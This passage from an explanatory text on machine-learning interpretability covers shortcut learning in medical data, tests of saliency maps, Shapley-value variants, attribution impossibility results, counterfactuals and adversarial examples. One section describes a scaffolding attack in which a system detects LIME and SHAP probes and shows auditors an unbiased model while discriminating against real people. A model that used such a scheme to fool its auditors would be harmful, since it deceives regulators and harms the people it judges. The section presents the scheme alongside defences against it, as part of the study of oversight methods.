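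Delzer and Bender measured the effect on images from Camelyon17, a public collection that includes both healthy tissue and tissue containing breast cancer that has spread. They used images from two hospitals, one with pink slides and one with more purple slides. They chose the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue came from the other. A network trained on 800 of these images correctly classified 99% of another 200 chosen in the same way. On 6,800 images in which each hospital supplied as much healthy as cancerous tissue, it was right 55.3% of the time. In the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it was right 9.2% of the time.

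The arithmetic explains why the first test missed the problem. Let *p* be the share of test images in which the shortcut points to the right answer, *a* the model's accuracy on those images and *d* its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

A model that looks only at colour has *a* = 1 and *d* = 0. It scores 98% when *p* = 0.98 and 50% when *p* = 0.5, close to the network's scores. Learning to recognise cancer perfectly would raise the score on the first test by only two percentage points. The network misclassified two of the 200 images, and they were the only two images in their group.

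A larger test set collected in the same way would still give a score of about 98%, with less uncertainty. The researchers therefore recommend averaging the accuracies of the groups, so that a rare group counts as much as a common one. This requires group labels, as does any score by subgroup. Testing at another hospital doesn't require these labels, but it can still miss a shortcut that both hospitals share.

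### Speech recordings with the speech removed

Another way to look for a shortcut is to remove the evidence the model should need. Liu and colleagues did this with the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in which people describe a standard drawing. They retrained a large speech network, wav2vec 2.0, to distinguish 255 recordings of people with probable or possible Alzheimer's from 242 of healthy people, and it was right 97.2% of the time. The same method reached only 81% on a Mandarin dataset, and 80.7% and 77.7% on two competition datasets made from Pitt recordings after noise removal.

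This gap made the researchers suspicious. They trained a network on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still predicted the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy. The equivalent figure for the Mandarin recordings was 64.1%. The researchers then cut out all the speech and joined the silences, so that the network could not use the length of individual pauses. A network trained on these silences was 98.9% accurate. On silences from the other three datasets, accuracy was between 56.7% and 61.3%.

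Liu and colleagues attribute the result to background noise and other recording conditions that differed between the two groups. When they removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings. The same cleaning barely affected accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings, so it probably preserved the useful information in the speech.

The researchers trained a separate network on the silences, so the silence test shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a network trained on full recordings would use it. The interviewer test is more direct, because that network had learned from participants' speech, and anything it carried over to the interviewer's speech must have been present in the recordings of both voices. The fall from 97.2% to 82% also suggests that the original network depended on noise. Noise probably also accounted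 for some of the 94.2% accuracy that an earlier study had reported on the uncleaned recordings.

Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same fault in five other speech datasets. They trained a simple classifier on the first second of each recording, on the silences, and on the full recording, using three ways of turning sound into numbers. They measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1.

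Using wav2vec 2.0 features, the silences scored 0.90 for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, while full recordings scored 0.87. The stuttering dataset had no healthy speakers, so the researchers instead predicted where each recording took place, scoring 0.89 from silences and 0.85 from full recordings. The problem appears to be common but not universal, since the silences scored only 0.46 for one of two Parkinson's datasets, compared with 0.74 for full recordings.

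Some of the high scores are also weak evidence. For depression, the score was 0.74 for both silences and full recordings. About 24% of the people in that dataset were depressed, so a model that called everyone healthy would score about 0.66. The dysarthria dataset has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, so a few unusual voices or microphones could change the result. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the models' performance comes from them.

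To identify such a shortcut, the researchers computed Shapley values, attribution scores that average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, for the dysarthria classifier. The most important features concerned loudness, a plausible shortcut because it depends on the microphone and how far away the speaker sits. The researchers removed it by adjusting all the recordings to the same overall volume, but the classifier trained on silences still scored 0.92, now using other features that worked just as well.

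### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

In all these cases the shortcut predicted a label. Many newer models learn first from unlabelled data, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and developers then build classifiers on their activations. These classifiers can still rely on irrelevant cues. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) cite studies of large pathology models whose activations encode which scanner produced a slide and how the laboratory prepared it, which made diagnoses based on those activations much less accurate. Without labels, the training procedure has no information about which differences between slides matter to a doctor.

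Anomaly detectors, which learn what normal images look like and flag any that differ, can also rely on unrelated cues. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kauffmann and colleagues found such a model was sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges in a digital image. In a factory, a detector with this weakness might flag good parts after a change in the software that resizes the photographs.

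Kauffmann and colleagues found the sensitivity by attributing the model's output to coarse and fine patterns across the image instead of to individual pixels. An ordinary heatmap is poorly suited to a cue that has no particular location. Bender and colleagues point out that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or scale, and cannot highlight something that is absent. In the tissue images, for example, the tint covers every cell, so a heatmap that highlights the cells could mean that the network is using their shape or their colour.

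Schnake and colleagues propose a more general solution. They write an image *x* as a weighted sum of patterns from a list chosen in advance, such as edges at various angles, plus a remainder. They can then score each pattern, for instance by subtracting it from the image and measuring the change in the output:

R_j = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − α_j d_j),

where d_j is the pattern and α_j its weight in the image. If a pattern turns out to be an artefact, they remove it from the inputs, so that no part of the model can use it. Somebody still has to recognise the artefact, and the list has to contain a pattern that matches it.

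### How well researchers can remove a shortcut

Sometimes cleaning the data is enough, as it largely was for the Pitt corpus. When it is not, researchers can try to correct the trained model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing this on small image datasets, most of which contained a shortcut that they had strengthened on purpose:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group.
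- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes that component from every image.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has really changed. If only the tint of some tissue has changed, the new image joins the training set with its old label, which weakens the link between tint and diagnosis.

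The table gives Delzer and Bender's results as the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. The first four methods had correct information about which images contained the shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
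| Blond hair; sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer; hospital's tint, in both diagnoses | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer; hospital's tint, in cancerous tissue only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Most corrections helped, but few came close to removing the shortcut. CFKD did best overall, although the comparison favoured it in some respects. Bender is one of its inventors, and the researchers used a second network, trained on data without the shortcut, as its teacher. In practice a human expert would have to judge the altered images, and anyone with shortcut-free data could simply train on it. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using fresh images, but here it had to reuse training images that the network usually already classified perfectly,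 which left it little to correct.

CFKD also failed on the second cancer task, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why. The altered images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to tell whether a changed cell was still healthy.

The other four methods require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with SpRAy, as someone facing an unknown shortcut might. It worked almost perfectly for the squares but gave no usable result for hair colour. In the smiling task, it placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a strong watermark, only 20% of which belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that anyone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated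 this.

Errors in these labels carried over into the corrections. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC reached only 57.0% on smiling and 68.8% on follicles, the latter worse than with no correction. Choosing between corrected versions of a network was also unreliable, because most of the validation sets had only two images in each rare group and a version could get both right by luck.

In the first cancer task, SpRAy grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture rather than by tint. Every image with the bar showed healthy tissue, so the bar was also a possible shortcut. Delzer and Bender had not planned it and had no labels they could use to measure its effect.

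## Explanation methods tested on models whose behaviour was known

Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps suggested that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag, and the researchers confirmed this by editing the tag out. People who rely on an explanation often have no such confirmation. Researchers have therefore tested how far explanations can be trusted by applying explanation methods to models they already understood in some respect, because they had erased what the model had learned, written its formula themselves or deliberately made it biased.

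### Heatmaps of networks that had learned nothing

Developers long judged heatmaps by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that the inventors of SmoothGrad, a popular method, relied on visual comparison because nobody knew what a correct heatmap would look like. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised tests that do not require a known correct heatmap. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap a great deal.

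In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input layer by layer until nothing the network had learned remained. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. In both tests, the researchers compared the heatmaps with those of the properly trained network for the same images.

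The simplest method the researchers tried computes the gradient, which measures how much the output would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Its heatmaps changed substantially in both tests, as did those of Grad-CAM, which applies gradients to a late layer of the network and marks broad regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation also computes gradients, but it produces cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They changed somewhat when the researchers shuffled the labels, but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

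Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird in their heatmaps after randomisation, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline remains because each pixel's gradient is multiplied by its value. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient. A digit pixel with the value 0.9 scores 0.45 if its gradient is 0.5 and −0.18 if its gradient is −0.2, so it stands out from the background in both cases.

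Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps. The edges in a photograph often belong to its main object, so a viewer who sees an outlined bird may wrongly conclude that the network relied on the bird.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images could have produced these results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond to it more than to the blank background. Correct heatmaps would then highlight the digit both before and after training, and their similarity would not be evidence for or against the method. Photographs with one large object in the middle may have the same effect.

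They therefore designed tasks on which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. For one task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the espresso's group and ignore the other. The network was right about 77% of the time. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photographs for an untrained one. In another task, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

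So guided backpropagation does depend on the network, at least when the picture contains something for the network to ignore. The original warning still holds for ordinary photographs. There, the method can produce a convincing heatmap even when the network has learned nothing, so the heatmap is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise the object.

Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence too. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a heatmap for every possible label and keep a pixel only if its score for the chosen label is more extreme than its score for any other. In a randomised network with 1,000 labels, each label is equally likely to have the most extreme score at a given pixel, so only about one pixel in 1,000 remains and the heatmap is almost blank. The method therefore passes, but this does not show that the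 pixels it keeps for a trained network are the ones that mattered to the network's output. Chaszczewicz argues that no such test can validate a method in general, because the result depends on the combination of method, network and task.

### Heatmaps that follow bright shapes

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the claim behind the horse example, that heatmaps reveal a shortcut because the network has learned it. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In another, half of the photographs of each animal had it, so it didn't help. The third version had no watermarks.

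The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, these networks' heatmaps should have marked the watermark much more strongly than those of the other networks.

Five attribution methods, including two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, did not reliably show whether a watermark had been a useful clue or a useless one in training. The researchers compared the importance each method gave the watermarked area with the average for the whole image. The area typically had about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from, and about the average when there was no watermark. Depending on the method and the networks compared, the presence of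 a watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this measure, while its usefulness in training explained 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks that had never seen one during training.

Clark and colleagues then stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. The pictures would look the same to a person, but under two of the methods, adding the bright watermark now lowered the importance of the area. Those heatmaps depended partly on how the software encoded brightness.

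Some of these results are less damaging to the explanation methods than they appear. Networks trained without watermarked photographs had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 on a set where most dog photographs and few cat photographs had a watermark. The watermark was affecting their outputs, so a heatmap that highlighted it was not simply wrong and would mislead only someone who took it as evidence of a learned shortcut. The researchers also ignored the signs of the scores, which in Adebayo and colleagues' tests were more sensitive to the weights than the outlines were. They used only one type of network, with each method at its default settings.

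The study still weakens the common inference that a classifier relies on whatever its heatmap highlights. A heatmap may highlight a bright tag even if the classifier has not learned to rely on it, so the horse heatmaps alone would have been poor evidence. The editing experiment avoids this problem because it measured the classifier's answers directly.

### Two ways to share out the same prediction

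Nobody can say exactly how much credit each pixel in a photograph deserves for a model's output. The standard explanation methods disagree even on formulas with two or three inputs, where the answer ought to be clearer.

Many of them use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a sum among the players of a cooperative game. To apply it to a model, imagine revealing a person's data one input at a time, in random order. Before anything is revealed, the best guess at the model's output is its average. Each new input moves the guess, and the input receives credit for the move. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

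φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs revealed before input *j*, and v(S) is the guess when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. The credits always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. SHAP, a widely used software package, computes or approximates these values.

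v(S) is difficult to define because a model cannot run with some of its inputs missing. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the results depend on how the software fills in the missing inputs. The paper uses a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5 and the output for the input (1, 1) is 1, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the two inputs.

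One version of the Shapley value, the marginal version, fills in a missing input with values from all the records. The conditional version uses only records that match the inputs already revealed. The guesses are then as follows:

| Inputs revealed | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, revealing x₂ never changes the guess, so x₁ gets all 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever input is revealed first gets the full 0.5, because x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is 1. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.25 on average.

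Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Suppose that x₁ is a person's postcode and x₂ their ethnicity, in a town where the two always coincide. The marginal version correctly gives ethnicity no credit if an auditor wants to know which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version correctly gives it some if the auditor wants to know whether ethnicity predicts the model's output. Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version, because explaining a model means identifying what its inputs cause it to output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used.

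In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional version of Shapley values gave credit to all seven of the others too. The conditional version is also fragile when few records match. If every patient's measurements are unique, revealing any one of them identifies the patient, so the first input revealed always gets all the credit and the ten inputs end up with equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise in the data would cause this.

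Another version fills the gaps from a single reference case, or baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the common all-zero baseline can give strange results because zero is often arbitrary. For example, it can mean comparing a patient's risk with that of someone who has no height or weight, which few people would want to know.

Choices like these help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes one should state them.

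### Why a score may not show what a change would do

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Researchers who studied the entry rules of cancer trials, for example, took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such conclusions do not follow in general.

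Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled.

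When a model has a single input, these properties require the score to be the output minus the average output. Suppose two models use the dose of a drug to predict a patient's chance of recovery. Doses in the data are spread evenly from 0 to 100 mg, and the predictions change in straight lines between the values in the table.

| | At 0 mg | At 50 mg | At 100 mg | Average | Score at 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
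| Model A | 0% | 60% | 80% | 50% | +10 points |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 0% | 50% | +10 points |

For a patient taking 50 mg, the dose scores +10 points in both models, so the score doesn't show that a higher dose raises model A's prediction and lowers model B's. A score of zero doesn't show that a model ignores the dose, either. If a third model used only the dose, and its prediction rose steadily from 0% to 100% as the dose increased, it would predict 50% at 50 mg. That is its average prediction, so the dose would score 0.

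The general proof uses the same method. The score depends on the model's average output, which depends on how the model behaves far from the patient in question. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore produce any score they like by changing the model only at distant inputs, leaving its behaviour near the patient untouched. The proof requires a type of model that can bend in a few places, as neural networks can, and data that include some distant values.

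Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the score whether the output will rise or fall. Let *p* be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose output rises, and *q* the lowest over all models whose output falls. By the theorem, *p* + *q* is at most 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the rule is no better than a coin toss in this worst case.

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether changing the input would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular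 data but were no better than guessing on images.

The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For the patient on 50 mg, running both models at 55 mg gives 62% for model A and 54% for model B, which answers the question. Finding out whether any nearby value would change the output takes more runs. If one in ten nearby values would do so, 22 random trials have a 90% chance of including at least one. A limit on how fast the output can change ensures that such values are not too rare.

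The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, under one set of assumptions, about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a ten-pixel watermark affected a model's output. This is easy for a small model. For an image with thousands of pixels that might matter, somebody first has to suspect a particular group of them, as with the asthma rule.

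### A biased model with innocent explanations

Another weakness of the marginal Shapley value is that it can depend on inputs that never occur in the data. To compute it for the model with two identical inputs, the software has to run the model on (0, 1). LIME also depends on artificial inputs. It makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Many of the copies may be unlike any real person, for example a 25-year-old with 30 years' work experience.

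Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could exploit this. *SHLIME* (2025) describes the situation they had in mind, in which a developer wants to use a discriminatory model for decisions about bail or credit, and a regulator can run the model but cannot see inside it. The developer combines three parts:

- a biased model, which makes decisions about real people;
- an innocent-looking model, which ignores the sensitive attribute;
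- a detector, trained to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create.

The combined system returns the biased model's answer when a record looks real and the unbiased model's answer otherwise. Real people are therefore subject to the full bias, while an explanation method that relies mostly on altered copies describes the unbiased model. Slack and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including the defendant records used to study COMPAS. LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations for classifiers deliberately built to discriminate by race.

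The deception works only against someone who relies on the explanation. The system still discriminates on real records, so a regulator could expose it by comparing its decisions about people of different races. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes a technical defence, a detector that looks for anomalies by comparing a model's answer for one record with its answers for similar records. *SHLIME* is a later attempt to make the two methods harder to fool.

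An honest developer can have the same problem without knowing it. The altered copies often lie outside the training distribution, so the model's outputs for them may follow a rule it doesn't use for real people. An explanation built from those outputs would then be unfaithful to the model's decisions about real people.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as the higher income that would have secured a refused borrower's loan, avoids scores altogether. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the usual definition. For an input x₀ with decision c(x₀), the method looks for the smallest change *v* such that

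c(x₀ + *v*) ≠ c(x₀).

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by making the change it describes and seeing whether the decision is different. In that respect, a counterfactual is more like Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy than an attribution score.

One decision usually has many counterfactuals. Suppose a lender approves a loan if an applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least 30, with both in thousands of pounds. Someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 reaches only 20 and is refused. An income of 50 would have been enough, and so would a debt of 5. An income of 44 with a debt of 7 would also have worked, since 44 − 14 = 30.

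Which change is smallest depends on how somebody decides to measure it. With straight-line distance in pounds, the nearest approved applicant has an income of £42,000 and a debt of £6,000. If the developer counts a pound of debt as harder to change than a pound of income, the nearest approved applicant has a higher income. The lender can therefore choose which true explanation to give, and that choice affects what the applicant tries to do next.

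A counterfactual also leaves out most of the model's reasons. Another lender might ignore debt and approve anyone with an income of at least 50. It would refuse the same applicant, and "you would have been approved with an income of 50" would be true of both lenders. An applicant told only this cannot tell whether paying off debt would help, whether the lender's rule treats other people differently, or whether income matters only because it is correlated with something else in the training data.

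A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest also shows that any smaller change would leave the decision the same. In practice, search programs take shortcuts and may miss the nearest one. Günther and colleagues prove that if a model could be any smooth function, counterfactuals without this guarantee do not narrow down its possible decisions about other cases. They become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

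### Where these methods have helped

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible answers to other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are informative if the output is known to change slowly and smoothly. The researchers conjecture that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. Rudin's alternative of using an interpretable model is also most practical in that case.

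The methods can give dependable answers within such limits. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the attribution methods they consider correctly recover how a linear model's output responds to each input. The gradient of any model that has one reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to an input affects the output. A non-zero marginal Shapley value, computed exactly, proves that the model uses the input somewhere, because an input it never uses always scores zero. However, the model may use the input only for unnatural combinations of input values, and a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input.

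For larger changes and more complicated models, success depends on the task. Gradients and LIME predicted the behaviour of some networks trained on tables much better than chance, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance when this would happen. Yona and Greenfeld could tell that their heatmaps marked the right object only because they had designed the tasks so that the network needed that object. Someone with an unfamiliar model can do something similar by training a similar network on data with a planted clue and checking whether the method marks the clue when, and only when, the network relies on it.

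The methods have been most useful for suggesting what to test. Günther and colleagues accept that unreliable explanations may do little harm in exploring data or debugging code, but are a problem for anyone who wants to contest a decision. A developer loses some time if an explanation is misleading, but an accurate one can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for, as the heatmaps of the horse photographs did.

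## Images altered slightly to change a classifier's answer

Lapuschkin and colleagues changed a classifier's answer by editing a visible tag out of a photograph. Much smaller edits can have the same effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly. The new versions looked almost identical to the originals, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

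Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. To make one, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label *l* and looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* such that

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where *f* is the classifier's answer. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried.

Random changes are far less effective than tailored ones. In tests on handwritten digits, tailored changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

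The tailored changes also worked on other networks. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to mislead another network, but made no errors on digits with larger random noise added. Some altered digits also misled networks trained on entirely different examples, so the fault could not be specific to one network or one training set.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with random images instead of photographs. They repeatedly changed the images at random and kept whichever one a network classified most confidently under each label. Within 50 rounds, they had images that looked like television static but that a digit-reading network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

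Static seldom fooled a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was about 22%. When the researchers evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. People could not recognise these images, but they could often see a connection once they knew the label. The "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. An image needed only features that distinguish one category from the others.

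Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network with an extra category for meaningless images. The network learned to reject the old ones, but a new search found others that it accepted. This still happened after they had repeated the retraining and search many times.

### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to slightly altered images because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Researchers had earlier attributed the vulnerability to the networks' complexity.

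Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Someone who knows the weights can raise each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each of the others by 0.01. Every pixel then adds 0.001 to the score, for a total of

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

If the person instead decides at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth as much. If the score is the log odds that a picture shows a cat, a shift of −10 lowers the probability from 99% to less than 0.5%. A shift of 0.1 in either direction leaves it at about 99%.

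Random testing therefore misses adversarial examples. To shift the score by 10, the random choices would have to match the weights at all 10,000 pixels, and the probability of this is 1 in 2^10,000. Even a shift of 1 has a probability below 1 in 10^22. A developer who added noise to a million pictures would conclude that the classifier was stable. Larger images widen the gap, because the tailored shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

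In a neural network, the effect of each pixel depends on the others, so there is no single list of weights to consult. Goodfellow and colleagues instead computed the gradient of the network's error for each pixel, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raised the error:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ *J*),

where *J* is the error and ∇ₓ *J* is its gradient. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces their best-known example, in which a network labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel had changed by about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

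The linear account is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

For deep networks, the linear account is at best an approximation. Many of these networks divide the space of possible images into regions. Within each region the output is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values, but the weights differ between regions. If the linear account were true, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the weights change more often along the path to an adversarial example than along a random path. The account also doesn't explain why training produces weights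 that let an imperceptible change alter the classifier's answer.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

To explain why slight alterations to an image can change a classifier's answer, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label. Networks learn these patterns, they argued, because training rewards the use of anything that predicts the label.

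Extending the invented classifier shows how this might work. Suppose each pixel's brightness, on some scale, varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.05 in cat photographs and −0.05 in dog photographs. The sign of a single pixel identifies the animal only 52% of the time. If the pixels vary independently, the sum of all 10,000 averages 500 for cats, with a standard deviation of 100, and its sign identifies the animal more than 99.999% of the time. Lowering every pixel by 0.1 moves the cats' average to −500, so the classifier labels almost every cat a dog.

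Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number *g*(*x*) computed from the image. With *y* = 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *g*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging allowed change to each image. In the example, each pixel is useful, with an average of 0.05, but not robust, because the change of 0.1 reduces the average to −0.05.

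To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, the researchers carried out an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They chose a new label for each training photograph. In one version of the experiment they chose it at random. In another they used a fixed shift, so that every dog photograph might receive the label "frog".
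3. They altered each photograph slightly until the network gave the new label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the new network did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs.

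| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed shift of labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The figures for the fixed shift are lower but more striking. With random labels, the visible shape of a dog barely helps predict the label, whereas with the fixed shift it predicts "frog". A network that learned only from visible shapes under the fixed shift would therefore get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something else from the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

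This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar faint patterns. Types of network that learned more from the altered photographs were also more easily misled by adversarial examples made for the original network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also reports such faint patterns in medical images, where they look like noise when researchers isolate them.

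### Three objections

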